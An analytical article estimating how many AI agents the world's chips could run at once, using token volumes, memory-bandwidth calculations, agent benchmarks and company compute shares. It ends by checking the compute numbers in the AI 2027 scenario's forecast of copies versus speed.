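An H200 performs as many operations per second as an H100, so the figures in the last column are directly comparable, and they are within a factor of three of one another. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch AI and Milkweed both relied on METR's software tasks, and the March estimate doesn't measure human work. It counts any agent that writes 100 tokens a second for eight hours as one employee. That comes to 2.9 million tokens a day, which is close to Epoch AI's 2.7 million only by coincidence. The same article suggests, without giving measurements, that such an agent is 10 to 100 times as productive as a person at code and documents, which would make its 6.8 million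 agents worth 68 to 680 million people. For work done by clicking through ordinary desktop software, it puts an agent at or below a person's speed, since agents there need 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps.

The March estimate also includes a figure based on revenue, offered as independent confirmation of the 6.8 million agents. AI providers earned about $90 billion a year, and an agent's output for a 160-hour month costs $864 at $15 per million tokens, so the revenue could pay for 8.7 million AI employees working 40 hours a week. But the 6.8 million agents run all the time, so they would supply the hours of 28 million such employees, about three times the revenue-based figure.

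The revenue calculation also treats input as free, on the grounds that the chips store most of what an agent has already read. Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 imply a cost of about $60 per million output tokens including the accompanying input, even with 80% of that input at the discounted price for stored text. The March estimate uses $25 for the previous version. Using $60 instead would reduce its total for that version from 5.2 million employees to 2.2 million.

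Both worldwide estimates include forecasts. Milkweed expected enough computing power to replace 10% of knowledge workers in 2026 and all of them in 2027, because the price of text at GPT-4's level had fallen from about $40 to $0.10 per million tokens in under two years. The March estimate puts the 2026 share at 0.7%. It assumes no gain in efficiency until 2028 because customers keep moving to newer and more expensive models, even though prices fall quickly for a fixed level of ability. It projects 72 billion digital employees by 2035, but its own multipliers, 60 times as many chips and 52 times the efficiency, give only 21 billion, or 34 billion if the chips are also busy 80% of the time instead of 50%.

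### Input, cached input and output

Agents read far more than they write, since each step sends the model the whole record of the task again. In the RE-Bench study, an eight-hour run used about 29 million input tokens and 499,000 output tokens, so output was less than 2% of the total. For November 2026, Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* lists output at 3.1% of tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 2.1% for its GPT-6 Luna Pro. Most of the input is text the model has processed before. The chips can keep the results of that processing in a cache, so rereading takes much less computation than reading new text. Downing (2026), in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, reports that agents on OpenRouter used 7.3 trillion tokens, mostly for rereading, while people used 1.4 trillion.

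An estimate of the workforce therefore has to count the same kinds of token in both the tokens processed and the tokens needed per task. Results from the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests in 2026 give a starting point for the tokens needed. Agents had budgets of 1.25 to 3.6 million tokens per hour of human work, counting everything they read and wrote. That is 10 to 29 million per eight-hour day, and the older RE-Bench runs used about 30 million. The table splits a range of 10 to 30 million into uncached input, cached input and output, using Epoch AI's assumptions for coding agents of 25 input tokens per output token and 80% of input from the cache.

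| Tokens counted | Tokens per working day | Workers, if 19 trillion a day counts the same tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Output only | 0.4–1.2 million | 16–49 million |
| Output and new input | 2.3–6.9 million | 2.7–8.2 million |
| Output and all input, including cached | 10–30 million | 0.6–1.9 million |

The middle row best matches Epoch AI's calculation from chips, which divides total arithmetic by arithmetic per token and so counts new input as well as output. Epoch AI describes its 19 trillion as tokens that GPT-5 generates, which would put the figure in the top row, but the middle row's range includes the published 7 million.

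Spending inside AI companies points to a similar number of tokens per day. In September 2026, ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* reported that OpenAI's researchers each used about $600 worth a day, with some above $7,000. At the $60 rate for Claude Opus 4.7, $600 would buy 10 million output tokens along with 250 million input tokens. Tunguz describes about three working days of agent running time for each day a researcher works, so eight hours of running time would use over 80 million tokens. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. If they are three times faster, they would use just under 30 million tokens to do what a person does in a working day. This rough calculation applies one company's prices to another's usage, but the result is at the top of the range from the tests.

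### Token volumes in 2026

The token volumes AI companies report have grown several-fold since Epoch AI's estimate. OpenAI (2025) reported 6 billion tokens a minute for its API in October 2025, and later more than 15 billion, when GPT-5.4 was its main model. Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) gave about 22 billion a minute for Google's API. Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026) reports nearly 32 billion for the same API in the third quarter, up from 7 billion a year earlier. The last column of the table divides each volume by 10 to 30 million tokens per working day.

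| Source of tokens | Reported volume | Trillion tokens a day | Equivalent workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, October 2025 | 6 billion a minute | 8.6 | 0.3–0.9 million |
| OpenAI API, 2026 | Over 15 billion a minute | 22 | 0.7–2.2 million |
| Google API, third quarter of 2026 | Nearly 32 billion a minute | 46 | 1.5–4.6 million |
| All Google products, May 2026 | 1.2 billion a second | 104 | 3.5–10 million |
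| All providers, May 2026 | 40 quadrillion a quarter | 440 | 15–44 million |

The companies don't say how much of this is input. Epoch AI, which reports the last two volumes, considers it very likely that Google's figure includes both input and output, and the API figures probably do too. It is less clear whether the figures include cached text. If they don't, the right divisor is 2.3 to 6.9 million tokens, and the numbers of workers are about four times higher.

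The API rows leave out ChatGPT and the Gemini app, so they don't show the companies' full capacity. But much of the traffic in the last two rows is search summaries and short chats, which companies often serve with small, cheap models. The same chips could not process as many tokens for agents running the largest models on long tasks. The estimate of 15 to 44 million assumes that all of the world's token traffic goes into work like the tests, and the number of agents the hardware could support may be quite different.

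Growth in tokens processed is probably slower than Epoch AI's estimate of around tenfold a year for Google's total. That total rose from 980 trillion tokens a month in July 2025 to 1.2 billion a second in May 2026, which is about 3.2-fold in ten months, or fourfold a year. Google's API volume grew 4.6-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Some of that growth may come from agents rereading longer records, which adds tokens without adding finished work.

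A single user can now use as many tokens as a whole company once did. According to The American Bazaar, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2026 that the heaviest user inside the company used about 100 billion tokens a month, or about 39,000 a second. If all of them were output, that person would be running about 770 agents continuously at 50 tokens a second each. With 25 input tokens per output token, the number would be about 30.

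## Estimates from the chips themselves: how many agents the hardware can serve

Token volumes reflect only what companies chose to run, so researchers start from the hardware to estimate how many agents the chips could support if they ran nothing else. They calculate how much arithmetic and memory traffic each token requires and compare that with what a chip can deliver per second. The results for the world's chips range from 7 million concurrent agents to almost 2 billion. Model size and the length of each agent's session explain more of that range than the number of chips does.

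### How chips serve a model

A model handles a request in two stages that place different demands on the hardware. In the first, called prefill, the chips run the whole input through the model at once. For each token, the model calculates numbers called keys and values, which it will use when processing later tokens. The chips save these numbers in memory as the KV cache. Since all the input is available from the start, the chips can process thousands of tokens each time they read the weights, so their arithmetic speed limits prefill.

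During decode, the model writes its output one token at a time. For every new token, the chips must move the weights and the session's entire KV cache from memory to the processors, which then do relatively little arithmetic on them. The limit is now memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data from its memory to its processors.

In May 2026 Epoch AI worked through both stages for Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi has a trillion weights but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token. The example uses Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips wired together to work as one machine. At half a byte per weight, the model takes up 500 gigabytes. The rack can read 576 terabytes a second from memory, so reading all the weights once takes 0.87 milliseconds.

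Every session in a batch shares that pass, so it takes the same time for 100 sessions as for 800. The sessions can't share their KV caches, though, because each has its own text. For a batch of *B* sessions, the time to write one token for each is roughly

$$t_{\text{step}} = \frac{\text{size of weights} + B \times \text{size of one KV cache}}{\text{memory bandwidth}}$$

Kimi stores the keys and values in compressed form, so its cache takes about 35 kilobytes per token, which is small for a model of its size. A session with 8,000 tokens has a cache of 280 megabytes, and reading about 1,800 such caches takes as long as reading the weights, which doubles the time per step. At 128,000 tokens, the cache grows to 4.5 gigabytes, and only 110 sessions have the same effect. An agent that has been working for hours on a large program can easily accumulate that much text and so take up far more of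 the hardware than a short chat.

### Why a rack stops gaining from larger batches

Epoch AI's main example is a request with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. For each user in the batch, the rack needs about 1 millisecond of arithmetic to read the input and 0.5 to write the output. Moving the data takes 869 milliseconds for the whole batch, almost all of it for reading the weights 1,000 times, plus 0.5 milliseconds per user for the caches.

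These two kinds of work can overlap. While the rack waits for data to write one batch's output, its idle processors can start reading the next batch's input, a technique known as chunked prefill. The time to complete a batch is then whichever total is longer:

$$t_{\text{batch}} = \max(1.5B,\; 869 + 0.5B)\ \text{milliseconds}$$

With fewer than about 870 users, moving data takes longer than the arithmetic, and each extra user adds to total throughput because the weights have to be read however many users there are. Beyond that, the arithmetic takes longer, so total throughput levels off at about 670,000 tokens a second and each extra user only slows the others down.

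The rack can serve many more than 870 users, though. With 870, each would receive about 770 tokens a second, far faster than most customers need. An operator can admit ten times as many users at a tenth of the speed each without changing total throughput. The 870 figure is also approximate, because Epoch AI gives the time for the arithmetic in writing as 0.3 milliseconds in one place and 0.5 in the combined formula. If the time is 0.3 milliseconds, throughput would level off at about 1,090 users.

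At 25,000 input tokens, throughput levels off at only 130 users. The model compares each input token with all the tokens before it, so an input three times as long needs up to nine times as many comparisons, and the processors reach full capacity at a much smaller batch.

Operators can also increase throughput with speculative decoding. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks the guesses in a single pass, keeping those that match what it would have written. One reading of the weights can then yield several tokens per session. Epoch AI estimates that this triples the speed of writing while memory is the bottleneck. It doesn't speed up the reading of input, so overall throughput rises by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

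### From one rack to the world's Blackwell chips

Calculations from specifications assume that chips always run at full speed. To correct for this, Epoch AI fitted its performance model to 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same core design as K2.6. The runs come from InferenceX, a public collection of tests by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. In the best fit, chips reached 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per step. That delay alone limits a session to about 200 steps a second, even if no other session shares the rack.

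The correction lowered the estimate for one rack from over 600,000 output tokens a second to 400,000. Without it, the theoretical model overestimated real performance fivefold on average, but by less in the tests with the highest throughput. The 400,000 figure is partly an extrapolation, because none of the best Kimi tests used close to a full rack of 72 chips.

By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 of the newer GB300 racks, which have more memory and faster 4-bit arithmetic. Together they hold 3.5 million chips. Epoch AI assumed that all of them ran Kimi K2.6 and that each user received at least 35 tokens a second, close to what several leading models delivered at the time. The middle column below shows the throughput Epoch published, and the last column divides it by 35 to get the number of agents, which Epoch didn't calculate.

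| Input per 1,000 tokens of output | Output tokens a second | Streams at 35 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 14 million |

Making the input 16 times longer, from the top row to the bottom one, cuts the number of streams by a factor of 40 on the same chips and model. Coding agents typically send requests of around 25,000 tokens, according to usage data that Epoch AI cites, and long sessions reach several hundred thousand.

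The bottom row of the table is probably too low for agents, because Epoch AI treated every request as a single exchange with no cached input. Suppose all 128,000 tokens are already in the cache. At 35 tokens a second, a step can last 28.6 milliseconds, including a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds. In the remaining 23.6 milliseconds, a rack running at 30% of its rated bandwidth can move 4.1 terabytes. Reading the weights uses 0.5 terabytes of that, and the rest is enough to read the caches of about 800 sessions. Across 48,000 racks, this comes to 38 million agents, nearly three times the figure in the table. This estimate would be higher with speculative decoding and lower if it included the time agents spend reading new program output.

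Other assumptions make the table's figures too high for the best models. Epoch AI rated Kimi K2.6 about level with GPT-5, which was then nine months old, and believes Kimi K2.6 is significantly smaller than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whose output cost 7.5 times as much. Fewer copies of a larger model would fit on the same chips. The calculation also leaves no chips for training. But the table counts only Blackwell racks, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the time, so it omits the agents that the rest could run.

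### Tests that replay agents' work

Since mid-2026, benchmarks have directly measured how many agents the hardware can serve. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays recorded coding sessions of up to 200 turns. Inputs range from 5,000 to 131,000 tokens and average 27,000. The test pauses after each command, typically for about one second, to imitate the time an agent spends waiting for a program to run (Artificial Analysis, *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*).

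The test doubles the number of simultaneous agents until the system misses its speed target, then searches for the exact limit. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open model, the targets are 20, 60 and 180 tokens a second, each with a maximum wait for the first token. Three-quarters of requests have to meet the speed target, so an operator can't raise the count by letting most agents run slowly.

Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives 57.5 concurrent agents per chip for the GB300, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and 1.4 for the H200, from the generation before. That is 41 times as many agents per chip, or 24 times as many for the same electrical power. By the usual measure of computing power, a Blackwell chip is worth only about 2.5 H200s.

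Much of the difference comes from memory. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* reports that the H200 competes well with newer chips on cost when few sessions run at once. When more sessions run, their caches no longer fit in the chip's fast memory, so the system has to move some of them to the server's ordinary memory and fetch them back, and the delays become unacceptable. Tuning may also explain part of the factor of 41, since Nvidia submitted its own settings for the GB300 while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 itself.

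The count of 57.5 agents per chip more likely belongs to a slower speed tier than to the one NVIDIA cites. NVIDIA links its claim of up to 20 times more agents per megawatt to the third tier, which Artificial Analysis sets at 180 tokens a second. If 57.5 agents wrote at that speed without pausing, one chip would produce 10,350 tokens a second. Epoch AI's corrected figure for Kimi is about 5,600 per chip, with much shorter inputs. The comparison is inexact because the models differ and the agents in the test do pause. At 20 tokens a second per agent, the chip would produce a believable 1,150, and each agent would still write at more than twice the pace of human thought by Epoch AI's measure.

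SemiAnalysis runs a similar test called AgentX, with contexts of up to a million tokens. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) argue in *AgentX* that the older tests, which fix the lengths of input and output, misrepresent how people now use models. In their recorded sessions, over 95% of the input comes from the cache. Agents also launch subagents, copies that each take on part of a task. SemiAnalysis found that subagents arrive in bursts, so adding sessions to a rack brings a lot of new text to read at once, and every agent waits longer for its first token.

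AgentX also measures the tradeoff between speed and number of agents that AI 2027 calculates. In SemiAnalysis's tests of the open model GLM 5.3 on GB300 chips, the most economical setting listed handled about 56 sessions at once and processed 15,700 tokens a second per chip. At a setting that gave each user 274 tokens a second, the system handled about 3 sessions and processed 3,600 tokens a second per chip, and the cost per million tokens rose from 4 cents to 18 cents. These costs are so low because most of the tokens are probably cached input, so they aren't comparable with prices for output tokens.

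### Chips shipped through 2027

The largest estimate, for the end of 2027, comes from *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, an Epoch AI study by Li and Bye (2026). They start from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory built into AI chips, because its supply limits how many chips manufacturers can make. They convert the shipments for 2025 to 2027 into an equivalent number of GB300 chips, then multiply by the number of agents that one GB300 can run.

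Agents running nonstop on the most capable models would work as many hours a week as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. A full week is 4.2 times as long as a 40-hour work week, so this equals 33 to 167 million agents running at once, which Stewart (2026) rounds to 30 to 170 million in *The Epoch Brief*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is at the low end, with 30 to 60 million agents. The same hardware could run 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees.

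If one GB300 runs 57.5 agents, as in the AgentPerf test, the DeepSeek figure of 1.9 billion agents would require roughly 33 million chips. Each GB300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, so the chips would have about 9.5 billion gigabytes in total.

Epoch AI's sales data offer a check on that number. Customers bought about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that new capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, sales from 2025 through 2027 will total 130 million H100-equivalents, or about 52 million GB300s. The two figures are within a factor of two of each other. That is reasonable agreement, since both depend on forecasts and the first also assumes that Li and Bye used a result close to 57.5.

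With 33 million chips, each GB300 would run only one or two copies of Claude Fable 5, and about five of the lightest frontier model in the study. The table lists these numbers alongside the other estimates and tests.

| Source | Model | Chip | Agents per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wccftech, AgentPerf result | DeepSeek V4 Pro | H200 | 1.4 |
| *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* | Not specific to one model | H200 | 1.9 |
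| Wccftech, AgentPerf result | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GB300 | 57.5 |
| Epoch AI, 25,000 tokens of input | Kimi K2.6 | GB200 and GB300 | 50 |
| Epoch AI, 128,000 tokens of input | Kimi K2.6 | GB200 and GB300 | 4 |
| Li and Bye, inferred from 33 million chips | Claude Fable 5 | GB300 | 0.9–1.8 |

The March 2026 estimate of 6.8 million agents worldwide now looks less like an outlier. Its 1.9 agents per H200 is close to the 1.4 that Artificial Analysis measured, even though it assumed a faster speed of 100 tokens a second. Li and Bye's highest figure is 280 times larger because it is based on about nine times as many chips and about 30 times as many agents on each. Both estimates could be roughly right for the hardware they describe.

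The calculated figure of 50 for Kimi at 25,000 tokens is also encouragingly close to the 57.5 measured for DeepSeek in AgentPerf, where the average input is similar. The agreement is partly luck, since the calculation assumes 35 tokens a second and no reuse of the cache, while the test allows reuse and may have used a lower speed.

The figure for Claude Fable 5 is harder to check because Anthropic doesn't publish the model's size, but Li and Bye's revenue estimate offers a clue. They calculate that a fifth of the hardware would earn $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year if it served paying customers at current API prices. The top of that range is about twice the bottom, as it is in the range of 30 to 60 million agents for Fable 5. A fifth of those agents is 6 to 12 million, so each would bring in about $430,000 a year, or $50 for every hour it runs.

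At that price, customers' spending would limit the number of agents, rather than the supply of chips. Li and Bye expect leading developers' revenue to reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027 if it keeps growing fivefold annually, which would pay for only 2.3 million agents at $50 an hour. But the price of a given level of performance is falling by a factor of about 13 a year, according to the Epoch AI research that Stewart describes. At that rate, the 30- to 60-fold difference in the number of agents between Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro is equivalent to about a year and a half of progress.

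Converting all memory into GB300 equivalents probably overstates how many agents the older chips can run. An H200 has about half the memory of a GB300, so it counts as half a chip, but in AgentPerf it ran a fortieth as many agents. This mainly affects shipments from 2025, when Nvidia was still moving customers to Blackwell.

Li and Bye also count chips from the date they are produced rather than the date they go into use. Data centres must first install and power them, so some of the hardware shipped in late 2027 will not run any agents until 2028.

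### How fast capacity is growing

Researchers usually measure the world's stock of AI chips in H100-equivalents, which compare chips by how many 8-bit operations they can perform per second. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calls this the most useful single number but an imperfect proxy for real performance. The measure ignores memory, so it misses most of the H200's disadvantage in running agents.

In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an alternative, the Inference Performance Index. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the index accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as computing power. By this measure, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore run almost 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier, because newer systems have more memory and faster links.

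At 4.6-fold a year, capacity doubles every five and a half months. This is faster than the 3.4-fold annual growth that Epoch AI projected in May, when it assumed a fixed model and input length and expected arithmetic to become the main constraint. One year's growth is weak evidence of a trend, and part of it comes from the one-time switch to rack-scale Blackwell systems. Computing power has grown more steadily over a longer period, by about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's data.

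If a company kept using the same model for similar tasks, it could run 4.6 times as many copies after a year of such growth. In practice, companies also move to larger models and give agents longer tasks. In Epoch AI's May study, increasing the input from 25,000 to 128,000 tokens cut the number of streams by a factor of 12, enough to cancel more than a year and a half of growth.

### What one developer could run

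No single company controls all the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were in operation, depending on how long installation takes.

| Owner or user, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| World, sold | 20 million |
| World, in operation | 12–16 million |
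| Google, all uses | 4–5 million |
| Meta, all uses | 2.3 million |
| OpenAI | 1.7 million |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more |
| xAI | 0.6–0.7 million |

The rows for Google and Meta overstate what their AI laboratories could use. Google rents about half its AI computing power to cloud customers or uses it to serve them. Both companies also need chips for recommendation systems, which Meta uses to choose posts and advertisements on its social networks. Google DeepMind probably had a little under half of Google's total. OpenAI and Anthropic own few chips but rent many, so a count by owner would miss most of their capacity. When chips are counted by user instead, OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's operating total, and the five best-equipped developers together probably had less than half.

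These estimates are rough. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical power of its data centres, which Epoch AI uses to estimate the number of chips. For other companies, Epoch AI relies on spending, press reports and analysts' figures. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) describes the numbers for Google DeepMind and Meta as especially uncertain.

The stocks are much larger now. If the world total grows 2.6-fold to 3.3-fold during 2026, it will reach 50 to 65 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. Google's chip partner Broadcom alone shipped 2 million in the third quarter, twice as many as in the second. In May, Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic to roughly quadruple their computing power during the year, which would give OpenAI nearly 7 million and Anthropic 4 million or more. Anthropic, at least, seems to have kept up that pace, since its spending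 on computing reportedly rose from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to nearly $10 billion in the third.

OpenAI's 7 million would be equivalent to about 2.7 million GB300 chips. A developer also needs chips to train new models and run experiments. In Epoch AI's 2025 estimate, only 44% of OpenAI's computing power ran finished models. The same share would now leave 1.2 million GB300s for running them. At one to five agents per chip, the range inferred for frontier models, those chips could run 1 to 6 million agents at once. With a model that needs as little computing power as DeepSeek V4 Pro, they could run about 70 million.

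The same adjustment lowers the 2027 forecast. A developer with an eighth of the world's computing power that used 44% of it to run models would have about a twentieth of the total capacity, enough for roughly 2 to 9 million frontier agents instead of 30 to 170 million. The leading developers' shares may well rise. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic keep quadrupling their computing power each year while the world's total triples, their combined share will double in two and a half years. A developer with a quarter of the world's computing power, using the same 44% to run models, could run 3 to 19 million agents.

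Even these totals include the chips that serve customers. By May 2026 Anthropic had cut users' quotas at peak hours because demand exceeded its capacity. To run a million extra agents on its own projects, a developer in that position would have to take chips from customers or training, or run most of the agents at night and on weekends, when fewer customers are working.

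## The AI 2027 forecast: trading the number of copies against their speed

A developer that wants a large workforce of its own agents has to reserve chips for it. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published AI 2027, a scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, does this and automates its own research during 2027. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the race to build stronger AI continues and one in which it slows. The authors wrote it as a prediction, not a recommendation. They considered 2027 the most likely year for general human-level AI, though their median dates were somewhat later.

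Romeo Dean, who co-wrote AI 2027, wrote the supplement that estimates the scenario's numbers of copies and their speeds. He describes the forecasts of chip production and each company's share as uncertain but informed, and the forecast of how the scenario's company divides up its chips as a best guess. The number of copies depends on all three forecasts.

### From the world's chips to the company's AI researchers

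Dean starts from 10 million H100-equivalents worldwide in March 2025 and expects 100 million by the end of 2027. Each year, chips get 1.35 times faster per unit of area and manufacturers produce 1.65 times as much chip area, so total computing power grows about 2.25-fold. Silicon is plentiful, since AI chips took up at most 3% of the suitable production lines at TSMC, the main manufacturer, in 2023. The tighter limits are high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins memory to processors. Dean expects suppliers to double their raw capacity for both every year, but newer designs are harder to make, so the chip area produced grows only about 1.65-fold.

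The leading company's share of the world's computing power, with OpenAI as Dean's example, rises from 5% at the end of 2024 to between 15% and 20% three years later. Its supply grows 3.4-fold a year and averages 15 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2027. The AI researchers run on 6% of that, which Dean rounds up to 1 million H100-equivalents. Experiments take 35%, generating training data 22%, training runs 20%, paying customers 13% and monitoring 4%. Dean keeps the AI researchers at 6% because a larger share would leave them too few chips to test their ideas.

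Most of the copies running at OpenBrain would be outside the 6% of chips that run AI researchers. The company also runs models to generate data and serve customers, and all three uses together take 41% of its chips. If each of the other copies needed as much hardware as a researcher, the forecast of 600,000 researchers for late 2027 would imply about 4 million copies in all. If one model did all three jobs, a fault in it would affect every copy.

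### Both ends of the trade-off

For 2027, Dean imagines a large chip built for inference, with 60 times the silicon of an H100, 17.8 terabytes of memory and a memory bandwidth of 720 terabytes a second. Nvidia's GB200 rack of 72 chips already has a bandwidth of 576 terabytes a second, but it counts as about 180 H100-equivalents, while the forecast chip counts as only 100. Dean is therefore assuming more than twice as much bandwidth per unit of computing power as the rack has.

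According to a footnote, the chip has 360 stacks of memory with 24 gigabytes each, which comes to 8.6 terabytes, half the stated total. The 24 is probably the mistake, because Dean's figures for Nvidia's coming chips imply 4 gigabytes per layer, or 48 for a stack of 12 layers, and 360 of those stacks hold 17.3 terabytes.

To fit as many copies as possible, Dean puts one instance of the model on each chip. Its 10 trillion weights take up 5 terabytes at half a byte each. Another 1.8 terabytes go to miscellaneous uses, which leaves 11 for the KV caches. An average session has 20,000 tokens, and the model has 250 layers with a hidden dimension of 50,000, meaning that each layer represents a token by 50,000 numbers. The model stores a key and a value for each of those numbers, at half a byte apiece, so one session needs

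$$20{,}000 \times 50{,}000 \times 250 \times 2 \times 0.5\ \text{bytes} = 250\ \text{gigabytes}$$

Only 44 caches of that size fit on a chip, but Dean gets 440 by multiplying the size by 0.1 to account for grouped-query attention, a design in which several parts of a layer share one set of keys and values. This adjustment appears only in a footnote.

The tenfold saving is reasonable. It leaves 25 gigabytes per session, or 1.25 megabytes per token. Kimi K2.6, the open model in Epoch AI's rack calculation, needs only 35 kilobytes per token, so the estimate allows Dean's model 36 times as much cache per token for ten times as many weights. The average session of 20,000 tokens is harder to defend, because agents on long coding tasks accumulate far more text. If sessions averaged 128,000 tokens, each cache would take 160 gigabytes, and a chip could hold 69 sessions instead of 440.

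A full chip has to read 5 terabytes of weights and 11 terabytes of caches to write one token for every session, which it can do 45 times a second. For the fastest copies, Dean spreads each instance over ten chips and limits the batch to ten sessions. The ten chips together read 7,200 terabytes a second, and each step requires reading only 5.25 terabytes, so every session gets about 1,350 tokens a second.

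| Setting, on 1,000 chips | Chips per instance | Sessions per instance | Data read per step | Copies | Tokens a second each | Total tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most copies | 1 | 440 | 16 TB | 440,000 | 45 | 19.8 million |
| Forecast for early 2027 | 4 | 300 | 12.5 TB | 75,000 | 230 | 17.3 million |
| Fastest copies | 10 | 10 | 5.25 TB | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.35 million |

Making the copies 30 times as fast cuts total throughput by a factor of fifteen, with nearly all of the loss at the fast end. The middle row is Dean's forecast for the first quarter of 2027, scaled down to 1,000 chips. Dean doesn't state how many chips share an instance, but four chips and 300 sessions reproduce the published speed exactly. The copies in this row write five times as fast as the slowest ones, while total throughput is only 13% lower.

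Caches make up 69% of the data read in the top row, 60% in the middle row and 5% in the bottom row, and the weights make up the rest. Total throughput falls in proportion to the caches' share. An operator would therefore have little reason to run at either extreme unless it badly needed very many sessions or a very quick answer.

### Limits other than memory

Dean counts only memory traffic because it usually limits how fast models write. On a chip with this much bandwidth, though, arithmetic capacity would probably be the limit. A model with 10 trillion weights needs about 20 trillion operations per token. A chip in the top row of the table writes 19,800 tokens a second, which takes 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. That is the most that 100 H100-equivalents could do with 4-bit numbers, running nonstop. The forecast for early 2027 requires 87% of that maximum.

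Real chips fall short of their rated arithmetic speed, reaching 65% of it in Epoch AI's fit for Kimi. Agents also have to read, and Epoch AI's assumptions for coding agents imply five new input tokens for each output token, so each output token takes six tokens' worth of arithmetic. With both corrections, the hardware Dean sets aside for early 2027 could produce about an eighth of the forecast output, enough for 300,000 copies at 29 tokens a second or 37,000 at 230. OpenBrain could have its ordinary Nvidia chips do the reading, but it would have to take them from another use.

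The gap is smaller at the end of the year, when Dean expects better algorithms to have cut the most capable model to 2 trillion weights. With the same corrections, the corrected figure is then about 40% of the forecast.

The fastest setting also depends on the links between chips. At 1,350 tokens a second, a step lasts 0.74 milliseconds. The ten chips must combine their results in each of the 250 layers, so they have about 3 microseconds per layer. Dean assumes links that fast. Epoch AI estimated, from a fit, a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per step on current hardware. Adding that delay would lower the speed from 1,350 tokens a second to about 175, and from 230 to about 107. Speculative decoding could perhaps triple these reduced speeds. So 230 tokens a second looks achievable for a single session, but 1,350 would require much faster links than today's.

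### The forecast for each quarter of 2027

Dean assumes that OpenBrain will value more copies and faster copies about equally, and so picks points near the middle of the curve. The number of inference chips for AI researchers rises from 4,000 in the first quarter to 10,000 in the last, while the model shrinks from 10 trillion weights to 5 trillion and then 2 trillion. The scenario text and the supplement's summary give other combinations of copies and speed. The table converts their multiples of human speed into tokens, using the authors' figure of 10 words a second for a person.

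| Forecast | Copies | Tokens a second each | Total tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplement, first quarter | 300,000 | 230 | 69 million |
| Scenario, March | 200,000 | 400 (30 times human speed) | 80 million |
| Supplement, second quarter | 400,000 | 290 | 116 million |
| Supplement, third quarter | 500,000 | 360 | 180 million |
| Scenario, September | 300,000 | 667 (50 times) | 200 million |
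| Supplement, fourth quarter | 600,000 | 430 | 258 million |
| Supplement's summary, end of year | 1 million | 667 (50 times) | 667 million |

In September 2027 of the AI 2027 scenario, 300,000 copies work at about 50 times human speed, so each does about a year of human work every week. The supplement has 500,000 slower copies in that quarter, but the hardware totals differ by only 11%. AI 2027 seems to assume the same trade-off between copies and speed, with OpenBrain running fewer, faster copies. For June, the scenario gives 250,000 copies running on 6% of the company's chips, but no updated speed.

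The summary's million copies are harder to reconcile, because they would write 2.6 times as much text as the fourth-quarter forecast with the same 6% of the chips. The quarterly numbers make sense if each session's cache stays at 25 gigabytes all year. Memory traffic alone would then allow 384 and 450 tokens a second in the last two quarters, close to the published 360 and 430, but a million copies would run at only about 280. To reach 667, each cache would have to shrink to about 10 gigabytes. That could well happen in a model with a fifth as many weights, since it would normally have fewer or narrower layers, but Dean doesn't show the calculation, so the quarterly figures are safer to quote.

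### How the inputs compare with 2026

The world has more chips than Dean expected. By the end of 2025, 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold, though not all of them were running yet, compared with a forecast of 18 million. The total will likely reach 50 to 65 million by the end of 2026, compared with a forecast of 40 million. Another year of growth at recent rates would bring it to between 135 and 220 million, well above the forecast 100 million.

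The forecast has been close for the leading company. If OpenAI quadruples its 1.7 million H100-equivalents during 2026, as Epoch AI expected, it will average about 3.7 million for the year, compared with Dean's forecast of 4 million. It would end the year with 10% to 14% of the world's chips, compared with Dean's forecast of 14%. The bigger world supply has so far gone mostly to other companies.

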